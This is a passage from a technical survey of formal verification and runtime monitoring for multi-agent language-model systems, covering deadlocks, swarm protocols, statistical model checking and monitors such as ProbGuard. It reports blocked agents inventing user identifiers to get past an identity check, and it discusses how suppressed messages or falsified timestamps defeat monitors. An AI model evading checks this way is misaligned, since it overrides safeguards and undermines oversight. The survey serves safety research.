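*Lean4Agent* (2026) instead assumes that a language model that starts a step under the right conditions can produce the required result. Its check can show that the steps of a workflow fit together, for example that an earlier step produces every file a later step needs. But a workflow that passes may still fail every time it runs, because the check assumes only that the model can produce the required results, not that it will.

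### Thirty properties for a host and its sub-tasks

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, wrote down what a designer might want to prove about a group of such agents. Their agents delegate tasks to one another through a protocol called Agent2Agent (A2A) and use tools through another, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The first of their two models describes a central host agent, which works as follows:

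1. A language model works out what the user wants and asks if the request is unclear.
2. The host looks up suitable agents and tools in a registry.
3. The language model splits the task into sub-tasks and records which depend on which. The result is a graph of arrows without loops.
4. An orchestrator sends out each sub-task when the ones it depends on are complete, and collects the results.
5. The host combines the results into a reply.

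The second model describes the states of a single sub-task. The sub-task starts as CREATED, waits for any other sub-tasks it depends on, and becomes READY. If the host hands it to another agent or tool, it passes through DISPATCHING. It then moves to IN PROGRESS and finally to COMPLETED. After a failure, the host may try again or choose a fallback, and if every recovery fails, the sub-task ends as ERROR. It can also end as CANCELED.

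Allegrini and colleagues defined 16 properties for the host and 14 for the sub-task:

| Kind | Host | Sub-task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every request eventually gets a reply |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | The host uses only agents and tools that have passed validation |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | Every request leads to a clarifying question or a plan |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
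| Reachability | 2 | 0 | A reply to the user is possible |
| Transition rules | 0 | 3 | A scheduled retry goes ahead if the retry policy allows it |

The formulas use a temporal logic that puts a letter in front of G and F. A means "on every run" and E means "on some run", so AF p says that p eventually holds on every run. One of the safety properties is

AG (the host invokes sub-task i → every sub-task that i depends on is complete)

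and one of the liveness properties is

AG (state = CREATED → AF (state = COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED))

Allegrini and colleagues provide these properties but do not check any system against them. They discuss which attacks the properties would help to stop, but leave deriving models from real code and looking for violations to future work. They also assume that the component validating outside agents works correctly.

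A check would probably have exposed a conflict among the properties. Suppose a sub-task ends permanently in ERROR. By the safety property above, no sub-task that depends on it can start. Another property forbids the host to reply until every sub-task has started, and a third requires that every request get a reply. The host can then satisfy all three only by abandoning the plan and making a new one.

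### Two agents that wait for each other

Allegrini and colleagues warn of circular delegation, in which agent A passes a task to agent B and B passes it back. Suppose each agent handles one task at a time, and the host asks A to draw up a budget. A asks B for the costs and waits. B can either answer or decide that it needs the total budget first and ask A for it.

| State | A | B | Possible next states |
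|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | working | idle | s1 |
| s1 | waiting for B | working | s2, s3 |
| s2 | waiting for B | waiting for A | s2 |
| s3 | finished | idle | s3 |

B's language model chooses between s2 and s3, so a model checker has to follow both. The run s0, s1, s2, s2, … violates the liveness property, because A's sub-task never ends. It violates no safety property, since nothing starts too early and an agent that only waits does no harm. The host's plan doesn't reveal the problem either, because it has no loops by definition and never included B's request to A.

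Allegrini and colleagues list the fairness property among those to verify but also describe it as an assumption. Assuming that every call gets a response would make a model checker discard the run through s2 as impossible and miss the deadlock.

A time limit would move A's sub-task to ERROR, which satisfies the liveness formula but produces no budget. A better fix is to attach to each request a list of the agents waiting for it, and have the program refuse to send the request to any of them. B then can't ask A. But two separate requests can block each other if A starts one and asks B while B starts another and asks A. Neither request goes to an agent on its own list, and in a leaderless network no agent sees both lists. Numbering the agents and letting each delegate only to higher numbers prevents all circular waiting, much as numbering the rescue drones prevented collisions. However, agent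 5 can then never ask agent 2 for help, even when it would be safe.

### Checking workflows before they run

*Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that extracts a workflow graph from existing code written in any of four common agent frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen. The tool then searches the graph for dead ends, exits that no path reaches, and paths that lead to a sensitive action without human approval. It treats every branch as possible, however unlikely the language model is to choose it. It does not try to prove that the model's outputs are true.

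The check took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that the tool found structural defects in 27% of 18 test workflows and that 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The tool's developers picked the workflows, so these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice. The method also needs a complete graph before the agents start, and Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents plan while running.

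The review also covers a study of a model checker that places an unconstrained language model inside a finite-state model and checks temporal-logic rules for memory, tool calls and human approval. Dantas and colleagues put the study in their high-risk-of-bias group, which is mostly preprints and early work with limited evaluations. The study therefore adds little evidence that the approach works outside its own tests.

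### Deriving each agent's program from one workflow

Designers can also rule out deadlocks by the way they write the system. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, have the designer write one global workflow. Their software, ZipperGen, then derives a separate program for each agent, a step called projection. Language-model calls, tool calls and human decisions are black boxes with fixed input and output types. A single instruction in the workflow covers both sending and receiving a message, so nobody can write a workflow in which an agent waits for a message that no one sends, and the state s2 above can't occur.

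Branches require extra messages. In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. An executor carries out the plan and sends its result to an agent called the orchestrator. If there is a review, the reviewer also sends the orchestrator a critique. When the executor finishes first, the orchestrator can't tell whether a critique is still to come, so the projection adds a message in which the planner tells it which branch was taken. Loops also need extra messages, because an agent that privately decides how often to repeat a step must tell the others each time.

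Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs never deadlock, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The proof covers any workflow in their language, including one that a language model writes at runtime, provided the syntax is valid and the types match. Writing such a workflow is much easier for a language model than writing several programs whose messages must match in every branch.

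The guarantee covers only coordination. In the example above, the executor starts work without waiting for the critique, which may be a bad idea for a dangerous plan but isn't a deadlock. A loop can also run forever if the agent in charge of it never decides to stop. The proof assumes that messages on each channel arrive in the order they were sent, and Bollig and colleagues leave for future work the problem of language-model calls that never return. No agent has to direct the others at run time, but someone must first write the whole workflow and assign each decision in it to one named agent.

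### Swarm protocols without a host

Furbach, Clorius and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)*, use projection for groups whose members must keep working when they lose contact. Their "swarms" are peer-to-peer systems of machines, such as the vehicles in a warehouse. A global protocol describes what the machines may do:

1. A transport vehicle requests a part (an event called partReq).
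2. A forklift brings the part to a pick-up point and announces the position (pos).
3. The vehicle collects the part (partOK), and the protocol returns to the start.

At the start, the warehouse door may close instead (closingTime), which ends the protocol. Projection turns the protocol into one small state machine for each role. The door's machine reacts to requests and collections but not to positions, which it doesn't need.

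Each machine keeps its own log of events, and new events spread to the other logs whenever there is a connection. All machines put the events in the same order, usually by timestamp, and work out the state of the protocol from their log. Suppose the vehicle requests a part at 7.59 pm, but the message is delayed. At 8 pm the door, which hasn't received the request, closes and logs the event closingTime. When the request arrives, every machine sorts it before closingTime. The protocol doesn't allow the door to close between a request and a collection, so all the machines ignore closingTime. The door's program returns to waiting for the collection, and it needs code to reopen the door.

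The theorem guarantees what Furbach and colleagues call eventual fidelity. Once every event has reached every machine, all machines agree on which events count, and those events form a valid run of the protocol. No machine has to coordinate the others. The guarantee also holds when several machines share a role. If two forklifts answer the same request, every machine counts the first delivery and ignores the second.

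Eventual fidelity permits temporary disagreement, so it does not guarantee safety properties such as "only one forklift delivers". This matters more if an action can't be undone. For example, if two agents may each pay an invoice, both could pay before hearing from the other. They would later agree that only the first payment counts, but the money would have left the account twice. To prevent this, an agent would have to obtain a lock or take part in a vote before paying, so it could not pay while cut off from the other agents.

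The theorem requires the protocol and its distribution of events to meet three conditions:

- Only one role records each type of event, and each event leads to a single next step.
- Each role receives its own events and those that directly precede them.
- Each role affected by a choice receives the events that settle it, with similar rules for loops and for branches that rejoin.

Sending every event to every machine meets the last two conditions but makes the machines complicated and slow. Furbach and colleagues give an algorithm that finds shorter lists.

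Their main advance is that engineers can combine protocols they have checked separately. In a second protocol, for a factory, the vehicle requests and collects a part, and an assembly robot then builds a car. The vehicle belongs to both protocols, so its events happen once for both when they are combined, while the robot may build the car before or after the door closes. Engineers can change the factory protocol and still reuse the warehouse machines, which the software adapts. The algorithm works from the separate protocols because the combined one can be exponentially larger, which is another case of state-space explosion.

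A valid combination of protocols can still be useless. If the factory's protocol had the vehicle collect a part before requesting it, the two protocols would put these steps in opposite orders, and the only event left in the combination would be the closing of the door. A swarm that only closed the door would still satisfy the theorem. Engineers can detect this problem by checking whether the steps they care about remain in the combined protocol.

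The theorem assumes that every event eventually reaches every machine, that all machines use the same order, and that each machine follows its projection. If the order comes from timestamps, an agent that has a slow clock or falsifies its timestamps could win conflicts it should have lost. The example machines run ordinary code, which the open-source toolkit Actyx can compare with the projection. A language-model agent would need a wrapper program that lets the model choose only among the events its role allows at that moment. The theorem would then apply whatever the model chose. But the model would still choose the contents of each event, so a forklift agent could announce a position where there is no part.

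### Checking messages as agents negotiate

Agents with competing interests may follow a protocol and still try to mislead each other. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a checker between negotiating agents. The checker compares each message with the rules of the negotiation before delivering it, and repairs messages that break them. It needs no host to plan the task, but every message has to pass through it. It checks individual messages and doesn't search all the ways a negotiation could go.

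Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two language models. In free conversation, the agents reached agreement about 97% of the time with one model and 93.3% with the other. With a fixed format for offers and replies, they always reached agreement. The difference is one or two failed negotiations out of 30 for each model, which is too few to show that the format helped. An earlier analysis found a much larger gap, which shrank after Albayaydh and Zhao corrected errors in the software that detected agreements. Adding the checker made the outcomes less variable with both models.

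In a second experiment, agents took part in a single-item auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In theory, each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. The auction's rules can't force agents to bid truthfully, and a checker can't detect a false bid, because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it. In a third task, three agents had to divide goods fairly. Only 4.2% of trials succeeded, and Albayaydh and Zhao report the task as a failure.

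Replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one may work better than just blocking it. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of agents that handle transactions for users. Although 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The blocked agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check. Another system in the review makes the language model produce a permitted action instead. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies tested different systems, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing forbidden actions, but they suggest that a blocked agent needs a permitted way to continue.

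### Checking what an agent commits itself to

A sequence of messages can break a rule even when no single message does. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, propose checking whole dialogues for such violations. A verification agent questions a language-model agent or observes it talking to a person. The verification agent translates each assertion into a logical rule, then combines these rules with the rules of the dialogue and the required properties. Verification fails if the combined set implies a contradiction.

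Suppose an agent that manages files asserts that a file more than a year old is unused, and later that an unused file can be deleted. The designers require that age alone never justify deletion. Each assertion satisfies this requirement on its own, but together they violate it. The two assertions could also come from different agents in a network, and then neither agent would have violated the requirement by itself. Nieves and colleagues consider only one language-model agent at a time, but the same logic would apply to several.

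The proposal includes no experiments. Its hardest step is translating ordinary text into logic, which Nieves and colleagues name as an open problem. A contradiction also doesn't show whether the agent was incoherent or the designers wrote too strict a requirement. Even if an agent's assertions are all consistent, it may still act wrongly, for example by deleting the wrong file.

### Translating requirements into formal specifications

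Every method in this section requires someone to state the requirement in a formal language. Few people who know what a system should do can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements from ordinary English. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck of the field and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations have the right meaning.

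Both numbers come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), and are not a range across 38 studies. The benchmark tests translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems. Each task describes a starting situation and a goal in one of three simple settings, such as stacking blocks or painting floor tiles. The language model has to write both in PDDL, and a program checks whether the result is equivalent to the correct version.

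The lower figure is for GPT-4o without extra training. Of its translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that could be solved, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In about 70% of cases, a planning program would therefore have solved the wrong problem without warning. The higher figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after training on the benchmark's examples.

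Neither figure is strong evidence about safety specifications for current agents. Both models date from 2024 and are out of date, and the tasks describe situations and goals rather than rules about what must never happen. In many of the errors, the models added object types that the given setting didn't use. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply when they ignored this mistake, so the low scores partly reflect a failure to follow the supplied format. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report over 90% valid syntax. They report that meaning was less reliable, but give no comparable percentage for it. They rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as very low.

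The danger itself is real at any error rate, because a proof of the wrong formula looks exactly like a proof of the right one. Take the requirement "a person must approve every payment". A plausible translation is

(¬pay) U approve

which says that no payment happens until an approval does. The formula has valid syntax and sounds right. But it allows a hundred payments after a single approval, and it also rejects a harmless run in which nobody approves or pays anything. Experts make such mistakes too, as the conflict among the host agent's properties shows.

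Requirements for a group of agents are easier to misunderstand than requirements for one. If two agents can make payments, a requirement for approval before payment leaves unclear whether an approval given to one also covers the other. Some translation tools ask the user about ambiguous wording, and others break a requirement into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues find that both approaches reduce errors without eliminating them. A tool can also generate sample runs that the formula allows and show them to the person who wrote the requirement, who may not be able to read temporal logic but would notice a run with one approval and a hundred payments.

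## Estimating the risk of failure while agents run

A proof that covers every answer a language model might give doesn't show how often the model gives bad answers. The invoice agent in the previous section may never pay without approval but still ask about the wrong invoice in one run out of 50, or one out of 5,000. Anyone who can run the agent can estimate that rate by counting its mistakes, though nobody can work it out by listing the model's inner states.

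Statistical model checking uses such counts to estimate, with an error bound, how likely a run is to satisfy a specification. Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking* that the system only has to be executable, so the method also works on black boxes and on systems with infinitely many states.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a group of agents completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when

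p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. After n such runs the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Estimating a probability that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 takes more runs. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the number that follows from Hoeffding's bound:

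n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

Here δ is the largest acceptable error and α is the chance of exceeding it. For δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, n is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs, and each run takes more computation in a larger group.

A designer who only needs to know which side of a limit the failure rate is on can often stop sooner. Legay and Delahaye describe a sequential test, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, that checks the results after every run. Suppose the aim is to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. The test tracks how much more probable the results so far would be at 3% than at 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 3, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. The test stops and accepts 1% when the ratio falls below 1/19, or 3% when it rises above 19. For example, 145 clean runs in a row are enough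 to accept 1%, and three failures in the first 20 runs are enough to accept 3%.

Language models make each run much slower. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation in which agents on a grid move until enough of their neighbours belong to their own group. Twenty runs took about two seconds with ordinary agents and 8,917 seconds when a single agent used a small language model to classify its neighbours. At that speed, 300 runs would take 37 hours and 18,445 runs 95 days on one machine, though runs can go on in parallel.

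Blando and colleagues found no difference between the two versions in the share of agents satisfied with their neighbours. But their settings imply about 320 agents, so one agent is 0.3% of the population, and they allowed confidence intervals up to 0.1 wide. Their comparison would probably not have detected a single faulty agent, even one that misclassified everyone.

### Learning a model of an agent as it works

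A failure rate for whole runs doesn't tell an operator whether the run now in progress is going wrong. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes a monitor that estimates this from the agent's current state. It works in four steps:

1. It records the agent's inputs and outputs, such as calls to the language model and to tools, and maps them to abstract events of the form "in this state, the agent took this action and reached that state".
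2. It adds each event to its counts and updates the probabilities in a Markov decision process.
3. It passes the updated process to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which answers queries written in advance.
4. It shows the answers to a person, and can raise an alarm or trigger an automatic response if one passes a limit.

Koohestani demonstrated this on RepairAgent, a single language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The agent's abstract states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". In the example, the agent follows up a hypothesis by searching the code 75% of the time and looking for similar function calls the other 25%. The queries are for the highest probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of steps to completion.

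These queries give the best case rather than a forecast. Suppose a code search leads to a fix with probability 0.8 and the other action with probability 0.4. The highest probability of success is 0.8, but an agent that continues to choose the code search 75% of the time, as observed, succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Similarly, the lowest expected number of steps can stay small while the agent wastes hours on bad choices, so it is a poor way to detect the endless loops that Koohestani hopes to catch.

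*AgentGuard* is a proof of concept and reports no test of whether its probabilities match what agents later do. Developers must define the states by hand, and Koohestani leaves groups of agents to future work.

### Intervening before a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain instead, so the model includes the agent's habits. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts the moves between these abstract states in past runs. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", a probability of 16.85%. The tool adds one to the count of every physically possible move so that it doesn't treat a move as impossible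 just because no past run contained it.

During a new run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given the current state. If this probability is below a chosen limit, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt so that the agent can change its plan.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. They learned each chain from 30 runs:

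| Response to a warning | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The last column gives the remaining runs, assuming that no run counts as both unsafe and completed. The strictest setting prevents almost all unsafe outcomes, but mostly by stopping runs before they reach any outcome. Completion falls by 49 percentage points, so the monitor stops about five in six of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished. Warning the agent leads to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones than stopping it at 0.5.

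A second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that runs on neural networks and handwritten rules and has no language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios:

| Required probability of staying safe | Warning time | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

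The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that always raises an alarm warns as early as possible, but its alarms don't help distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. At 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. One gave 0.01 seconds, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to compute its answer.

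Thirty runs are also too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take at least 530 runs for the household agent and up to 100,000 for some tasks. For driving, a weaker guarantee takes 185 to 1,016 runs. The results above are evidence that the monitor is useful, but the probabilities it displays may be far off.

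The shortage of data would be worse for a group. If each of ten agents has eight abstract states, the group has 8¹⁰ possible combinations of states, or about a billion. Counting how many agents are in each state, as in the foraging models, reduces this to 19,448 if the agents are interchangeable. Thirty runs would still leave most of those combinations unvisited.

### Smoothing out false reports

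*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to make agents harder to mislead. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1, receives its neighbours' numbers, and prompts a language model for a new one. The agents repeat this until they all agree, but some of them report false numbers. In randomised smoothing, an agent gives its model the same prompt many times, adding a little random noise to the inputs each time, then discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest.

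The accompanying certificate divides the possible answers into regions, such as "below 0.5" and "0.5 or above". It guarantees that the most likely region stays the same if the false reports shift the inputs by less than

r = (σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the size of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely region, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely region, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128. The shift stays within this radius if one neighbour misreports its number by 0.1, but exceeds it if two do, because their combined shift is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. The probabilities come from sampling, and even if every answer falls in one region, establishing p₁ = 0.9 with 95% confidence takes 29 calls to the model.

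The certificate covers one decision by one agent. It also applies to the most common answer, whereas the agents act on an average. If 60% of the answers are 0.45 and 40% are 0.9, most answers are below 0.5 but the average is 0.63. A stable decision can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues expect repeated questions to expose a dishonest neighbour, but a neighbour that tells the same lie every time looks consistent. They also argue that errors shrink as they pass from agent to agent through the network, but they support this with approximations rather than a proof.

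In the simulation, ten agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo were arranged in a ring, and each received reports only from its neighbours. False reports moved the honest agents' final numbers by 0.1251 on average, and smoothing cut this to 0.0129. The improvement is large, but the simulation used only one set of starting values and a model that is now several generations old.

### Monitoring when no one sees the whole group

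Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share a service that crashes if all three call it at once. The safety property is G ¬(a ∧ b ∧ c), where a means that A is calling, and likewise for b and c. Each agent's monitor records only that agent's calls, so no single monitor can detect a violation.

Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, solve this by rewriting the formula. After each step, every monitor replaces the parts it can check with "true" or "false". It sends what remains to a monitor that can check more of it. A run might go like this:

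1. At step 0, A and B call the service. C's monitor sees that C did not, so it can rule out a violation at this step. The other two monitors can't.
2. At step 1, all three call. C's monitor sends A's monitor the open question of whether A and B were calling too.
3. At step 2, A's monitor fills in A's call and forwards the question about B.
4. At step 3, B's monitor fills in B's call and reports the violation, two steps late.

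Bauer and Falcone prove that the delay never exceeds the number of monitors. In their simulations with three monitors, this method needed about a quarter as many messages as a central monitor for random formulas, and 8% as many for the common pattern "this never happens". However, every message must arrive by the next step. The data networks in cars can ensure that, but language-model agents on the internet have no such network.

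Without a shared clock, the order of events is uncertain. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) considers agents whose clocks differ by at most a known amount. If that amount is one second and the logs show A's call ending half a second before C's began, the calls may still have overlapped. If each of 20 agents changed state once within the uncertain period, a monitor may have to consider about a million (2²⁰) combined states. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) explains that, unless P = NP, no monitor for arbitrary conditions on the group's state can be accurate, avoid interrupting the system and always run in polynomial time, all at the same time.

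Lost messages cause a more basic problem. Suppose a monitor has received reports that A and B are calling, but none from C. Either C is idle, or C is calling and someone has blocked its report. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it must answer "safe" or "violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an attacker can suppress messages and a violation involves events at two or more agents, no monitor can always be right, always give a definite answer and always meet its deadline. A monitor that must be right and on time therefore has to be allowed to answer "unknown".

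Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each agent number its events and regularly send a short summary with its latest number and the time. A gap in the numbers shows that a report was lost, and a missing summary shows that an agent has been silenced. The monitor classifies the group as safe only up to the latest time that every agent's reports cover. In tests on a simulated surveillance swarm of four vehicles, with a language model as planner, separate monitors on each vehicle wrongly classified the swarm as safe in all nine incidents. A central monitor without the summaries did so in three, and the new design did so in none. The summaries made up less than 7% of the data sent.

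The new design still sends its evidence to one central verifier, and it assumes that agents report their own events honestly. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) proves that monitors that are spread over the group, may crash and can't rely on any time limit can decide only properties that don't depend on the real-time order of events at different members. This excludes, for example, "an agent that opens a file after another has finished changing it sees the new version". Adding more verdicts, such as "unknown" or "probably", doesn't help. Time-stamping the system's responses helps with this property if the monitors may also report a fault that did not occur in the current run but that they can show the system could produce.

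### When the counts stop applying

All the sample sizes above assume independent runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that each step of a language-model agent depends on the steps before it. This means 300 steps of one run can't be treated as 300 independent samples, but whole runs can still be independent if each starts afresh and the agents keep no memory between runs. Repeating tasks can also reduce the effective sample size. If 300 clean runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the outcome depends only on the task, the effective sample size is 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Similarly, 300 runs of a ten-agent group don't count as 3,000 samples, because the agents in a run influence one another and may make the same mistakes if they share a model.

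The runs must also resemble actual use. Suppose agents fail on 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 1% of test tasks are hard but 20% are hard in practice, the measured failure rate will be about 0.2% and the real rate about 2.1%. An attacker can make every task hard, and samples of ordinary use can't be used to estimate how likely that is. The monitor can also make earlier runs unrepresentative. ProbGuard learns from uninterrupted runs, so its counts may not describe how an agent behaves after a warning.

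The abstract states may also leave out something important. In ProbGuard's stove example, if the limit is ten minutes, a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago. The monitor therefore assigns them the same risk, although the second has almost run out of time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover such errors, which more data can't correct. Splitting the state into several periods would help, but would require runs that cover each new state.

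Finally, the counts describe one version of the language model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* notes that after an update, engineers must estimate the probabilities again from new runs. This is true even for a monitor that keeps learning, if it keeps its old counts. Suppose it has recorded 10 failures in 1,000 visits to a state, and an update raises the true rate from 1% to 10%. After 100 more visits, it will have recorded about 20 failures in 1,100 and will report a risk of about 1.8%.

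## Conventions that form in populations of language-model agents

A failure rate measured over whole runs applies only to groups of the same size as those tested. To predict what happens at other sizes, researchers have measured how a single agent responds to others and used that to calculate how a population of such agents will behave. Much of this work uses the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and score points if they pick the same name. Agents gain nothing from group-wide agreement and cannot see the whole group, so if everyone eventually uses the same name, that is an emergent liveness property.

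A simplified version, the minimal naming game, shows how this can happen without a leader. Each agent keeps a list of names. A speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. Here is one possible run with four agents:

| Meeting | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
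|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A invents Q and tells B | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2. C invents M and tells D | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3. A tells C "Q" | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4. C picks Q and tells D | Q | Q | M, Q | M, Q |
| 5. B tells D "Q" | Q | Q | M, Q | Q |
| 6. A tells C "Q" | Q | Q | Q | Q |

After six meetings, no agent has any other name left, so the convention is permanent. Which name won depended on chance. If C had picked M in the fourth meeting, C and D would both have kept only M, and the group would again have been split two against two.

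### A bias that the first choice doesn't reveal

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of the naming game in which both agents pick a name at the same time. Each gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. The prompt lists the agent's last five meetings but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a population. With 24 agents and ten names, groups using three of the four models agreed on a name by round 15, after no more than about 30 meetings per agent. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

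The names were arbitrary letters, so each should have won equally often. To see whether it did, Ashery and colleagues offered only two, Q and M. They also tested how firmly an agreed name holds. They gave every agent a memory full of agreement on one name, then made some agents use the other name in every meeting. The last two columns give the smallest number of these committed agents that made the whole group switch:

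| Model | Agents picking M with no memory | Runs ending in M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Agents tested alone showed no significant preference, but the Llama groups nearly always settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

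The bias comes from how agents react to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has played M and then Q, with a mismatch each time, returns to M with probability 0.85. If it has instead played Q and then M, again with mismatches, it returns to Q with probability only 0.45. Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true if one tests only an agent's first choice, but testing one agent with every possible history would provide the information needed to deduce the bias.

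Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that nobody can distinguish such results from recall of training data, which may have described the naming game and its outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that memorising the outcome wouldn't explain why the strength and direction of the bias differ between models. The bias also appeared when Ashery and colleagues used random strings as names. The origin of the agents' habits matters little for predicting the same agents in the same game, but it matters a great deal for whether the findings extend to tasks that the training data didn't describe.

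The committed agents resemble the Byzantine members of an agreement protocol, but the numbers in the table are not proven limits. They come from ten runs per test (three for Llama 3) and a single strategy, endless repetition. For most of the models, the group also had to switch within 30 rounds to count as overturned. An attacker with a better strategy or more time might need fewer agents. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any attacker, so the property "once agreed, the group keeps its name" fails for them even when no agent is faulty.

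### Where large groups become predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded the model's probability of choosing each name for every memory an agent could have. With two names and a memory of up to five meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. They stored the probabilities in a table, and simulated agents drew their choices from it instead of calling the model.

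This turns a language-model agent into a small probabilistic program that a modeller can write out in full. It works only because the game tightly restricts what an agent can see. A table covering a memory of ten meetings would need 1.4 million entries, and a table for free conversation would be impractical. The table seems accurate within the game. Of 64 entries compared with live answers from the model Phi-4, four differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three.

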